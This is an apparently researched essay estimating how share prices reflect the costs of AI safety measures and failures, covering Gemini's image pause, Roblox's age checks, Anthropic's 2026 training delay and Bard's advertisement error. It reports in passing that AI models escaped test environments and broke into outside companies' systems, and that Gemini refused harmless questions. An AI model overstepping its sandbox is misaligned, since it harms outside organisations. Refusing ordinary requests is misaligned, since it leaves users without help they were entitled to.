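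Zuckerberg said he had already given the warning about security on earlier calls, and Wehner's forecast that costs would grow by 50 to 60 per cent in 2018 repeated earlier guidance, so investors had already had the chance to price both. Zuckerberg added that Facebook could have offset the extra security spending by investing less in new products, but had chosen not to. The lower margin therefore resulted from both decisions, and accounting rules provide no basis for attributing it to just one. Morningstar listed data protection among the reasons for the lower margins, but reduced its estimate of Facebook's value only slightly.

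Roblox provides a better test. On its online platform, users, many of them children, play games made by other users. After lawsuits and investigations over the grooming of children, it began requiring age checks for chat in January 2026. On 30 April it cut its forecast for the year's bookings (roughly what players spend on its virtual currency) from $8.28–8.55 billion to $7.33–7.60 billion, lowering the midpoint by $950 million. CNA's *Roblox shares tumble* (2026) reported that the shares fell 19 per cent the next day, or $7.5 billion of a $39.55 billion market value.

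Roblox described how its age checks were costing it money. Its finance chief, Naveen Chopra, explained in CNA's *Roblox slashes annual bookings forecast as new safety features take their toll* (2026) that users were communicating less since the checks began. That made games less likely to spread from player to player, and could in turn affect the platform's app store ratings. Roblox also found it harder to sign up new users.

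Roblox had other troubles, but investors already knew about the main ones. Roblox's *Q1 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026) listed a ban in Russia since December 2025 and a slowdown after an exceptional year, and described the resulting deceleration as expected. It called the effect of the age checks "greater-than-expected". Because a share price responds only to surprises, the age checks could have caused most of the fall in the shares even if they caused a minority of the slowdown. Investors did have some warning, since Chopra had said in October 2025 that safety policies would contribute to a harder 2026, according to ChannelNews' *Roblox Tightens Safety Rules As User Growth Slows And Forecast Cut* (2026). But they had not expected so large an effect, since analysts' average forecast for bookings was still $8.38 billion just before the cut, according to Quartz (2026).

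The amount is also plausible once growth is taken into account. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, a loss of $7.5 billion in value corresponds to $600 million of lost profit a year for ever, or 63 per cent of the missing bookings. That is too much, because app stores and the makers of the games take a large part of every dollar players spend. But Roblox was growing, and a smaller platform today also means fewer users to grow from. If the lost profit would have grown by 4 per cent a year, the formula becomes yearly loss / (r − g), where g is the growth rate, and the required first-year loss falls to $300 million, about a third of the missing bookings.

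There are still reasons to treat the $7.5 billion as an upper estimate. Roblox had an incentive to blame a responsible policy with temporary effects rather than fading popularity. Analysts also worried about competition from Fortnite and from Grand Theft Auto VI, due in November. And the forecast cut made the company's future harder to predict in general. Analysts at Jefferies said it suggested "limited visibility" and left them unsure that even the new forecast was cautious enough.

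Safety measures were only part of the reported explanation for Roblox's next two falls. On 30 July the shares lost 14 per cent in after-hours trading, when the company forecast third-quarter bookings of $1.58–1.65 billion against analysts' estimates of $1.77 billion. CNA's *Roblox's algorithm, safety changes dent bookings forecast; shares slump* attributed the weak forecast partly to safety measures, but also to a change in the recommendation algorithm, which now steered younger users towards games that earn less per hour. At the end of October the shares fell another 19 per cent after hours, even though bookings of $1.7 billion had beaten the forecast. Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026) attributed this fall mainly to the fading popularity of two hit games from 2025, and said the safety tools had also reduced use. A reporter could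 accurately describe both falls as coming after new safety measures, but the measures were the main news only in April.

### The size of the Gemini figure

Alphabet gave no forecast of what the Gemini pause would cost. The capitalisation argument can still be run backwards, from the fall in value to the yearly loss that would justify it:

yearly loss = r × fall in value = 0.08 × $97 billion ≈ $7.8 billion

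The paid version of Gemini cost about $20 a month, or $240 a year. To lose $7.8 billion a year, Google would have had to permanently lose about 32 million subscribers because its chatbot could not generate images of people. Google had begun selling that subscription only two weeks before the pause.

The calculation treats the whole subscription as profit, although the service costs money to run, which makes the number of lost subscribers too low, and it assumes that the lost profit would never have grown, which makes the number too high. A simple correction for growth is to use Alphabet's own ratio of market value to profit. Its market value of about $1.8 trillion was roughly 24 times its 2023 profit of $73.8 billion, largely because investors expected that profit to grow. The table applies both methods to three of the figures for Alphabet's loss.

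| Loss in market value | Yearly loss at 8%, no growth | Subscribers at $240 | Yearly loss at Alphabet's own ratio | Subscribers at $240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $97bn (Dow Jones, as reported) | $7.8bn | 32 million | $4.0bn | 17 million |
| $73bn (abnormal, 26 February) | $5.8bn | 24 million | $3.0bn | 12 million |
| $18bn (abnormal, day of the pause) | $1.4bn | 6 million | $0.7bn | 3 million |

All of these numbers assume a permanent loss, but Google announced a temporary pause, and on the day of the large fall Demis Hassabis spoke of a couple of weeks. If Google had lost profit only during the six months the pause eventually lasted, it would have had to lose $97 billion to account for the fall, more than the whole company earned in 2023. A more realistic guess might be that a million subscribers left for six months, which would have cost $120 million. That is less than a hundredth of 1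 per cent of Alphabet's value, too little for anyone to detect in the share price.

So neither the $97 billion nor the smaller figures in the table can be the profit that Google gave up by switching off pictures of people. Caution may still have been expensive, because investors may have taken the pause as a sign of how Google would treat its other AI products. On the Friday, Prabhakar Raghavan had promised extensive testing before the feature returned. If investors concluded that Google would release all its AI products later and make them refuse more requests, the profits at risk included those from search, and a loss of 5.4 per cent of Alphabet's value would no longer be out of proportion.

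A delay alone would not explain Alphabet's 5.4 per cent loss. By the delay formula, a loss of that size means that all of Alphabet's profits, including those from the search advertising it was already selling, arrive nearly nine months late. Investors would have had to expect users to leave for competitors and stay there. Ben Reitzes, the analyst quoted by BNN Bloomberg, did fear this for search, but his reason was that people might find Google unreliable. Gemini had given false or biased answers and had refused harmless questions. Users might leave a search engine for either reason, but the first is a cost of failure and the second a cost of caution.

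The timing also counts against this version. If investors took the pause as a sign that Google would become more cautious everywhere, they could have acted on it the same day, but Alphabet's shares rose that day. The $97 billion can be read as the cost of the pause only if investors took another trading day and a weekend to work out what it meant. But the capitalisation argument assumes that investors price a measure as soon as they hear of it.

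## Anthropic's safety delay of November 2026 and the rise in its shares

Alphabet paused a feature that had already embarrassed it, and Roblox revealed the cost of its age checks together with a weaker forecast, so it is hard to separate investors' reactions to the safety measures from their reactions to the accompanying bad news. Anthropic's case is cleaner. On Monday 30 November 2026 it announced a delay to its next model and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher, at $106.45, adding about $190 billion to its market value, although by the capitalisation argument they should have fallen.

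### What Anthropic announced

Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which argues that AI developers need to slow down enough to keep their systems safe. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities, from November to January to allow time to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. WPXI reported that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Amodei was not satisfied with progress by January.

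Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) lists several other measures in the essay. Anthropic was holding back general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. It would wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help build its successors. It was also moving technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment and security. Amodei asked Congress to impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. Investors learned all this at once, so even a perfect measurement of their reaction would not isolate the effect of the six-week delay.

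Part of the news was also already public. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported in October that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company had disclosed the delay in its prospectus and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) repeated the disclosure on the day the shares listed. The prospectus and the essay probably describe the same delay. If so, attentive investors learned on 30 November mainly that it would last at least six weeks and might be extended.

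Some critics doubted that the delay was a safety measure. Freedom Bunker quoted one who suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and relabelled the slip as restraint. In that case the announcement would also contain bad news about the company's engineering, which would make it a less clean example of how investors react to a safety decision. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see the new one. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

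The prospectus also disclosed real safety failures. Four of Anthropic's models had escaped their test environments and reached outside computer systems. Investors had known this for five weeks, including every day the shares had traded, so it was not news on 30 November.

### The trading day

The shares closed at $91.88 on Friday 27 November. On Monday they opened at $96.71, reached $108.99 and closed at $106.45, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* gives an opening price of $96.62. With either opening price, about a third of the day's gain had occurred by the first trade.

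It is uncertain exactly when the essay appeared, but it was probably public by mid-morning, and perhaps before trading began. Freedom Bunker was already describing the industry's response at 11.34 a.m. in New York, two hours after the exchange opened. The MarketBeat alert suggests a slightly earlier time, since it listed the delay among the day's news when the price was $98.85 and about 71 million shares had traded, less than a fifth of the day's final volume.

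If the essay appeared after the market opened, it cannot explain the first $4.83 of the day's $14.57 gain. If it appeared earlier, investors could already account for it in the opening price, and two-thirds of the gain came later. In either case, more than half of the gain came after the price passed $98.85, when the delay was already in the headlines. Investors may have needed a few hours to digest a long essay, but other news or other buyers are at least as likely to have pushed the price up during the day.

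Anthropic's market value rose by a reported $190 billion to $1.42 trillion, counting the shares now outstanding. On a fully diluted basis, the same rise in share price is worth about $260 billion.

### Other reasons to buy the shares

Anthropic joined MSCI's global share indices at the close of trading that day. Funds that copy an index have to buy its new members whatever the price, and *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) lists this forced buying among the causes of the rise. The effect can be large when few shares are for sale. Anthropic's public offering raised $93.5 billion at $83 a share, or about 1.1 billion shares, 8 per cent of the total. Business Standard's *Anthropic shares tumble after record IPO as AI trade faces reality check* cited an estimate that index funds could buy up to 30 per cent of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. That presumably means 30 per cent of the shares open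 to trading, since the offering covered only 8 per cent of the total. Traders who knew of the inclusion in advance could also have raised the price earlier in the day by buying shares to sell to the funds at the close.

The second piece of news was a Reuters report, cited by 정 (2026) in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Such a finding could persuade investors that Anthropic's models were more capable than they had thought, and that governments and companies would pay for them. Cloudflare rose 11.9 per cent that day and Palo Alto Networks 10.1 per cent, so investors were clearly trading on security news. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* still linked the encryption work to the rise in Anthropic's shares at the end of the week.

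There was also a new revenue estimate from Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities. MarketBeat reported that he thought Anthropic's annualised revenue could approach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October. The estimate's effect on the share price depends on what investors had expected. If they had expected $85 billion and still paid the same multiple of revenue, the estimate alone would have raised the price by nearly 5 per cent, adding about $59 billion to the company's market value.

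Anthropic's shares were also recovering from a bad first week. They had closed below the $83 offer price on 24 November and touched $73.85 the next day. 정 mentions bargain hunters as a likely source of demand. Investors who thought the fall excessive had reason to buy whether or not Anthropic delayed its model, and some had evidently begun buying on Friday, when the shares rose 11 per cent.

Other AI shares did well too. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45 per cent and Alphabet 7.4 per cent, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reported gains of more than 10 per cent for the storage makers Seagate and Western Digital. Someone who wants to own more AI shares in general is likely to buy Anthropic among them. Alphabet's rise is especially awkward for the idea that investors were rewarding caution, since Google had announced no delay. (Alphabet owns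 part of Anthropic, so the two rises are not fully independent.)

Later the same day, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If investors took the proposal as a sign that OpenAI might slow down too, they had less reason to fear that Anthropic would fall behind.

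### Why the normal return is unknown

The market model normally uses returns from at least 120 earlier trading days. Anthropic had been listed for eleven days, including weekends and a public holiday, and only five close-to-close returns preceded the announcement.

The table below shows closing prices from the listing to 4 December. It leaves out Tuesday 1 December, so the change shown for 2 December covers two trading days. The prices for 19 and 23 November come from Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket*, and the price for 24 November comes from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). The price for 25 November comes from MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 10.9%*, the price for 27 November from finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 27* (2026), and the prices for 2 and 3 December from MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC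 (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*. The price for 20 November is the one that matches the 8.5 per cent fall reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Wipes Out Post-IPO Spike* (2026). The last column assumes 13.3 billion shares outstanding.

| Date | Close | Change since previous close shown | Change in market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 19 Nov (listing) | $97.17 | – | – |
| Fri 20 Nov | $88.91 | −8.50% | −$110bn |
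| Mon 23 Nov | $87.64 | −1.43% | −$17bn |
| Tue 24 Nov | $81.91 | −6.54% | −$76bn |
| Wed 25 Nov | $82.79 | +1.07% | +$12bn |
| Fri 27 Nov | $91.88 | +10.98% | +$121bn |
| **Mon 30 Nov (delay announced)** | **$106.45** | **+15.86%** | **+$194bn** |
| Wed 2 Dec (two days) | $111.78 | +5.01% | +$71bn |
| Thu 3 Dec | $121.04 | +8.28% | +$123bn |
| Fri 4 Dec | $126.00 | +4.10% | +$66bn |

The rise on 30 November is the largest in the table, but the shares also rose sharply on nearby days. They had risen 11 per cent on the previous trading day, without a safety announcement, and rose 8 per cent three days later. Over the four trading days after the announcement they gained 18 per cent, more than on the day itself. On 4 December the price ranged from $111.52 to $128.27, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), a difference larger than the dollar gain on 30 November.

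The standard deviation of the five earlier returns is 7.7 per cent, or about $94 billion a day, but five returns are too few to estimate the true standard deviation precisely. If Anthropic's daily returns follow a normal distribution, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4.6 to 22 per cent. A rise of 15.9 per cent would be very unusual if the true figure were at the lower end of that range, but ordinary if it were at the upper end.

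How much Anthropic's shares normally move with the market is equally unclear. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) describes how they slipped on 23 November while the Nasdaq 100 rose about 5.8 per cent. On 27 November they rose nearly five times as much as the Nasdaq Composite, and on 4 December they rose while Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD each lost around 8 per cent. A line fitted to so few and such contradictory days would be a poor guide to the shares' normal behaviour.

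That leaves the market-adjusted model, which gives an abnormal return on 30 November of 14.4 per cent, or $177 billion, measured against the Nasdaq. If Anthropic's shares normally move three times as much as the Nasdaq, the abnormal return was 11.5 per cent, or $142 billion. If Alphabet is a better guide to how an AI developer's shares would have moved that day, it was 8.5 per cent, or $104 billion. All three figures still include the effects of the index funds, the cryptography report and the revenue estimate.

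### What a six-week delay should cost

The delay formula applied earlier to the September sell-off gives an estimate of the cost that does not rely on the day's price movement. With continuous compounding, in which interest builds up at every moment instead of once a year, it becomes:

cost of delay = value × (1 − e^(−r × t))

Here r is the discount rate, t the delay in years and e the constant 2.718. For short delays the result is close to that of the yearly version. Before the announcement, Anthropic was worth about $1.23 trillion. At a discount rate of 10 per cent and with a delay of six weeks (6/52 of a year), the cost is

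$1,230 billion × (1 − e^(−0.10 × 6/52)) ≈ $14 billion

This is 1.15 per cent of the company's value, or $1.05 a share, and about a seventh of the standard deviation of Anthropic's daily share-price movements. The table shows that the comparison depends little on the exact assumptions.

| Delay to all profits | 8% discount rate | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | $11bn | $14bn | $21bn |
| Three months | $24bn | $30bn | $45bn |
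| Six months | $48bn | $60bn | $89bn |

Even the largest figure, for a six-month delay to everything Anthropic earns, is smaller than one standard deviation of its daily movements.

The $14 billion is probably too high an estimate of what the delay alone cost. Anthropic kept selling its existing models and had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Smaller-scale research continued during the pause, which will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic was also short of computing power, and had spent $5 billion in the third quarter on capacity bought at short notice. If it could use the chips meant for pretraining to serve customers, the delay may have brought in some revenue.

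The formula also leaves out losses that could be much larger, especially from falling behind rivals. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* cites data from the payments company Ramp in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 13 per cent of business spending on AI, against 8 per cent for Claude Fable. If the delay made Anthropic 5 percentage points more likely to fall behind for good, and falling behind would halve its value, the expected cost would be 0.05 × 0.5 × $1.23 trillion, or about $31 billion, twice the cost of the delay itself. The pause in general releases could also be expensive, since it keeps finished models from paying customers and has no end date.

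Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development, think the delay will barely slow technical progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the group's model, though the group suspects the true figure is slightly higher. If Anthropic's profits slipped by three days instead of six weeks, the cost under the formula would be about $1 billion. This estimate is rough because customers may wait the full six weeks for the next model even if Anthropic's later progress catches up.

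The 14-day wait got less attention in the headlines but may cost more. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapidly accelerating AI progress, nearly all white-collar work would be automated about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the delay to superintelligence at 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two results are not independent. Delaying all of Anthropic's profits by four weeks to 37 days would cost $9 billion to $12 billion.

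### Whether investors rewarded the delay

A safety measure can raise a company's value if shareholders gain more from it than they lose. One possible gain is trust. 정 reported the view that stronger safety measures had made Anthropic more credible, and Amodei's essay describes how responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers. Such a gain is plausible for a company that sells mainly to businesses, many of which give its models access to their code and data. But for trust to explain the whole abnormal gain of 14.4 per cent, starting one training run six weeks late would have to raise Anthropic's profit by 14.4 per cent in every future year. At October's rate of sales and with unchanged margins, that would require almost $12 billion a year in extra revenue.

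Another possible gain is better standing with regulators, an explanation that *Anthropic-Aktie* calls an interpretation, not proof. Shareholders might also profit if Congress adopted Amodei's proposals, because rivals would then have to accept delays that Anthropic had partly chosen already. Critics such as Tech Trenches object that testing and waiting periods are easier to bear for a company that has just raised tens of billions of dollars than for a smaller competitor. That advantage would also be a reason to buy the shares. But investors had little reason to expect such a law soon, because the essay named no bill or sponsor and Donald Trump had dismissed Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September.

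The delay could also make an accident less likely. To offset a cost of $14 billion, it would have to lower the chance of a disaster that wiped out the company by a little over 1 percentage point. A reduction of that size is conceivable, since Anthropic's models had already broken into other organisations' systems during tests and a thief could copy a model's weights. To explain an abnormal gain of $177 billion, the reduction would have to be 14 percentage points. If six weeks of extra work could achieve that, investors had greatly underestimated the risk of such a disaster when they priced the shares on Friday.

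These gains may well be real and may together exceed the cost of the delay, but they are a much less convincing explanation for a rise more than ten times that cost, on a day with so much other news. Commentators also disagreed on the direction of the effect. MarketBeat classed the delay as neutral news in one alert that day and as negative in another, while listing revenue growth and the MSCI inclusion as positive in both. There is also no sign in chip shares that investors took the delay as the start of a wider slowdown, since the main chip index rose 2.74 per cent, whereas it had fallen sharply after Amodei's September essay.

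Forced buying by index funds does not fully explain the rise either. If it had only pushed the price up temporarily, the shares should have fallen back once the funds had finished buying. They slipped by 2.6 per cent before trading opened on Tuesday, but by Wednesday's close they were 5 per cent above Monday's close. Further index purchases and new information may have helped keep the price up by then.

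Tech Trenches concludes that nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay, but also that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. The second conclusion is too strong, because the shares would still have closed 15.9 per cent higher if investors had subtracted the full $14 billion from Anthropic's value and the other news had added 17 per cent.

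## The case that price falls measure what safety failures cost

Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people because the pictures had embarrassed the company, and investors may have sold Alphabet's shares for the same reason. On this reading, investors learn bad news about a product and its makers from the failure, and the pause only confirms it. The fall in market value then measures the cost of the failure, and the company would have lost at least as much without the pause.

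### What investors learn from a failure

After a safety failure, the developer may have to pay fines, settle lawsuits and repair the product. These costs are usually small for a company the size of Alphabet, so the argument rests mainly on what investors learn from the failure.

Investors cannot inspect a model's quality directly, so they have to infer it from how the model behaves in public. Suppose a product is worth $40 billion if it is reliable and $10 billion if it is not. Investors who see a 20 per cent chance that it is unreliable value it at $34 billion. The product then makes a public mistake that an unreliable product is three times as likely to make as a reliable one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is unreliable rises to 43 per cent, and its value falls to about $27 billion. The company loses nearly $7 billion in market value even if the mistake costs nothing to correct.

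A safety failure can also make customers trust a product less. A business that relied on it may switch to a competitor or demand a lower price, so investors have to allow for the lost revenue.

On this view, the decision to pause a faulty feature matters much less than the fault itself. Managers who serve their shareholders will pause the feature only if leaving it running would cost more. Suppose leaving it running would drive away customers worth $10 billion, while pausing it costs $2 billion. If the company's market value falls by $2 billion, reporters may call that the price of caution, although the pause has saved shareholders $8 billion. The argument is weaker when a developer restricts a product to protect people who are not its customers, because the restriction may cost shareholders more than it saves them.

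### Lost reputation as a remainder

Economists who study corporate misconduct have a method for estimating lost trust. They take the abnormal fall in market value, subtract every cost they can identify, and attribute the rest to reputation:

reputational loss = abnormal fall in value − fines − legal costs − repairs

Karpoff and Lott (1993), in *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud*, called this remainder lost reputation. The largest application is by Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, who studied 585 companies that American authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, these companies lost 38 per cent of their market value as the news came out. The false accounts had made them look more valuable than they were, so part of the fall only corrected an inflated price, and the study subtracts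 that part too. Its average results, applied to a company worth $1 billion, give this breakdown:

| Part of the loss | Share of the loss | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of the inflated price | 24.5% | $93m |
| Expected legal penalties | 8.8% | $33m |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% | $253m |
| Total | | $380m |

The same subtraction works for an AI failure. The invented developer in the first worked example, worth $500 billion, had an abnormal loss of $15.1 billion on the first day. If investors expect $1 billion in fines, $2 billion in legal costs and $0.5 billion in repairs, the reputational loss is the remaining $11.6 billion.

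The main objection to the method is that the remainder contains everything the researcher has not subtracted, including random price movements. The 95 per cent range for the developer's total loss ran from about $0.4 billion to about $30 billion. Subtracting $3.5 billion shifts this range without narrowing it, so the reputational loss lies somewhere between −$3 billion and $26 billion and, unlike the total fall, is not statistically significant.

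The remainder also includes the effects of other news. If a rival's product launch took $8 billion off the developer's value that day, the method would count all of it as lost trust. It would do the same with a correction like the $7 billion one above, where the product had never been as good as investors believed. Karpoff and colleagues could estimate their correction from the misstated accounts, but there are no such figures for a chatbot's failure.

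The cost of misconduct is also hard to measure because the news often comes out in stages. Karpoff and colleagues added up the share-price reactions to a series of announcements, but Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, object that leaks and unrelated news can distort such a total. They studied Britain, where financial regulators at the time made a single announcement after finishing the investigation and setting the fine, and private lawsuits seldom followed. Starting from 341 enforcement cases between 2001 and early 2011, they found reputational losses nearly nine times as large as the fines.

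Armour and colleagues also tested whether the price falls reflected the profits companies lost when regulators made them stop doing something, and ruled this out. Those lost profits correspond to what a safety measure costs an AI developer. In the British cases, share prices fell far more because of the misconduct itself than because a profitable activity had ended. This is good support for the view that price falls measure what failures cost, although the evidence comes from financial firms and listed companies that had broken rules, not from makers of faulty chatbots. Armour and colleagues also cite Haslem, Hutton and Smith, whose study of ordinary corporate lawsuits found smaller reputational losses, possibly because it included less serious cases.

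Another way to isolate reputation is to look only at events with few direct costs. In *ESG Reputation Risk Matters* (2023), Nicolas, Desroziers and colleagues searched 114 million tweets about large American companies for sudden bursts of criticism of their environmental, social or governance record. They discarded any burst within five days of an earnings report or news of a controversy. Share prices fell by an average of 0.29 per cent over two days around the remaining 665 bursts, which would be $1.5 billion for the invented developer. Prices had begun to fall the day before the burst, so in some cases the fall may have prompted the criticism.

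### The Bard advertisement of February 2023

The clearest AI example of a large share-price fall without a safety measure is Google's launch of Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. Google introduced Bard on 6 February 2023 with a promotional video in which the chatbot stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The Conversation explained that the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken them. Reuters was the first to point out the error, on 8 February. Marketing Beat's *Alphabet shares fall after Google AI Bard ad fluffs chatbot answer* reports that the error came to light just before a live-streamed presentation by Google.

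Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9 per cent during the day and closed about 8 per cent lower, a loss of roughly $100 billion. The EastAfrican's *Alphabet shares dive after Google’s chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023) reported trading volume of nearly three times the average of the previous 50 days. The shares had lost 40 per cent in 2022 and risen 15 per cent in 2023 before the fall, so they were still up about 6 per cent for the year.

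Alphabet's 8 per cent fall is too large to dismiss easily as ordinary variation. Even if its abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent at the time, which is high for such a large company, the fall was more than three standard deviations. Google withdrew no product, so the fall cannot reflect the cost of a safety measure. A year later, Alphabet lost a smaller share of its value over Gemini, when a pause could have contributed to the loss. A chatbot's public mistakes may therefore be enough to cause a fall of this size.

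The residual method would attribute almost the whole $100 billion to lost reputation, since there was no fine and correcting a video costs next to nothing. In Fortune, Bove's *A robot's $100 billion error* (2023) also tied the fall to the mistake in the advertisement. The headline of Coulter and Bensinger's Reuters report, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, mentioned only the error, but the report's first sentence gave a second cause, that Google's presentation had "failed to dazzle". They wrote that both fed worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft.

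Microsoft had launched a chatbot for its Bing search engine on Tuesday, the day before Alphabet's shares fell. If investors priced in that news the same day, Alphabet's share price already reflected it when trading began on Wednesday, so the launch cannot directly explain the fall.

Microsoft's launch may still explain why the fall was so large. A wrong answer about a telescope matters more to investors when a rival has just released a competing product. Suppose that on Tuesday night investors saw a 10 per cent chance that Google would lose its lead in search, and thought that this would halve Alphabet's value. If Wednesday's news raised the chance to 26 per cent, the shares should fall by about 8 per cent (16 percentage points times one half, ignoring the small discount already in the price). Without Microsoft's launch, the same error and presentation might have raised the chance by only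 a percentage point or two.

The effects of the error and the presentation are much harder to separate, because investors learned of both within a few hours. Prices from the minutes between the Reuters report and the start of the presentation would help, but they would not reflect the reaction of investors who took longer to decide. The error may also have made viewers judge the presentation more harshly, in which case the $100 billion could not be divided exactly between the two.

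iTnews Asia's *Alphabet shares dive after Google's Bard makes mistake in ad* reported that Microsoft's shares rose by around 3 per cent before losing some of the gain. Microsoft was worth about $2 trillion, so the gain peaked at about $60 billion, more than half of what Alphabet lost. This suggests that some investors expected business to move from Google to Microsoft, but were less sure of Microsoft's gain than of Google's loss, since Alphabet's shares stayed down.

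The error probably contributed to a $100 billion fall, but daily prices cannot show by how much. The loss also reflects investors' fear of competition, which can lower a developer's share price without any failure.

### Failures that barely moved the share price

More serious failures have since had much less effect on share prices. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had intruded into other organisations' systems during security tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates OpenAI's first disclosure to 21 July, Anthropic's to 30 July, Meta's to 5 August and Google's to 18 September. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares at the time, so only Meta's and Google's disclosures could move the developer's own share price.

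Meta announced that its recently released model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside company's service. The news agency dpa-AFX (2026) reported in *Meta-Aktie stabil* that Meta's shares were down 0.09 per cent at $588.26 before the exchange opened. Soon afterwards they reached $601.23, about 2 per cent above their price before the disclosure.

Google's case looked worse in that it told the public only in September, after a newspaper asked. Its model had entered three companies' systems in May, and the company that ran the tests had told the developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google argued that disclosure had been unnecessary because the model had stopped each time and done no harm. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* reported that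 Alphabet's shares were up 0.25 per cent in after-hours trading that Friday.

| Failure | Organisations or people affected | Reported share-price reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Bard's wrong answer, February 2023 | Prospective users | About −8% on the day |
| Gemini's images, February 2024 | Users | −4.4% two trading days after the pause |
| Meta model's intrusion, August 2026 | An outside company | −0.09% before the market opened |
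| Gemini's intrusions, September 2026 | Three outside companies | +0.25% after the market closed |

The last two figures are first reactions from outside regular trading hours, when few shares change hands, not abnormal returns for a full day. With a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent, even a full-day loss of up to almost 3 per cent would be hard to distinguish from normal daily variation. The disclosures may therefore have cost Meta and Alphabet something, but there is no sign of a loss as large as the one in February 2023.

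A longer window would not settle the matter, because it could include a fall that there is little reason to connect with Google's disclosure. On the Monday after the disclosure, the Nasdaq rose 2.26 per cent to a record, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026). By Wednesday, Alphabet was among the shares pulling the market down, which WAM's *US stocks close lower as Treasury yields rise* (2026) attributed to higher interest rates on government debt.

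Meta's shares had moved far more on product news. In July they gained more than 8.3 per cent over four days, helped by the release of Muse Spark 1.1, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Eyes Best Weekly Finish In Over 2 Months* (2026). Investors appear to have cared much more about the model's capabilities than about its break-in a few weeks later.

The reactions may have been weak for several reasons. Investors partly expected the news, since CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* described Meta's case as the third of its kind in recent weeks. They could also blame the testing company, whose mistake had given the models access to the internet. And both developers earn most of their money from advertising, which the intrusions did not threaten.

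Financial news rarely covers safety failures that leave the share price unchanged. *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved* (Holloway, 2026) is an exception. If journalists wrote only about failures followed by a fall of 3 per cent or more, the average reported loss would be at least 3 per cent, even if the average failure cost shareholders nothing.

### Harm that shareholders do not pay for

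The intrusions also differ from the Bard and Gemini episodes in who bore the harm. Bard's mistake and Gemini's pictures suggested to Google's own users that its products were poor. The intrusions affected organisations that, as far as anyone has reported, had no business with the developer. Customers who get false answers can take their business elsewhere, but outsiders can make the developer pay only through a court or a regulator.

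Studies of other kinds of misconduct show the same difference. In Britain, Armour and colleagues found reputational losses only when a company had wronged its customers or investors. When the victims did not trade with the company, as in cases of money laundering, the announcement of a fine had no detectable effect on the share price.

Pollution is another harm that falls mainly on outsiders. Karpoff, Lott and Eric Wehrly studied 478 environmental violations from 1980 to 2000. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, share prices fell by an average of 1.69 per cent on the first reports of an allegation. Legal penalties and clean-up costs were large enough to account for the losses, and the remaining reputational loss was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Losses increased with the size of the eventual fine or damage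 award but did not depend on the type of harm. For fraud, by contrast, the same researchers had attributed more than 90 per cent of the penalty to lost reputation.

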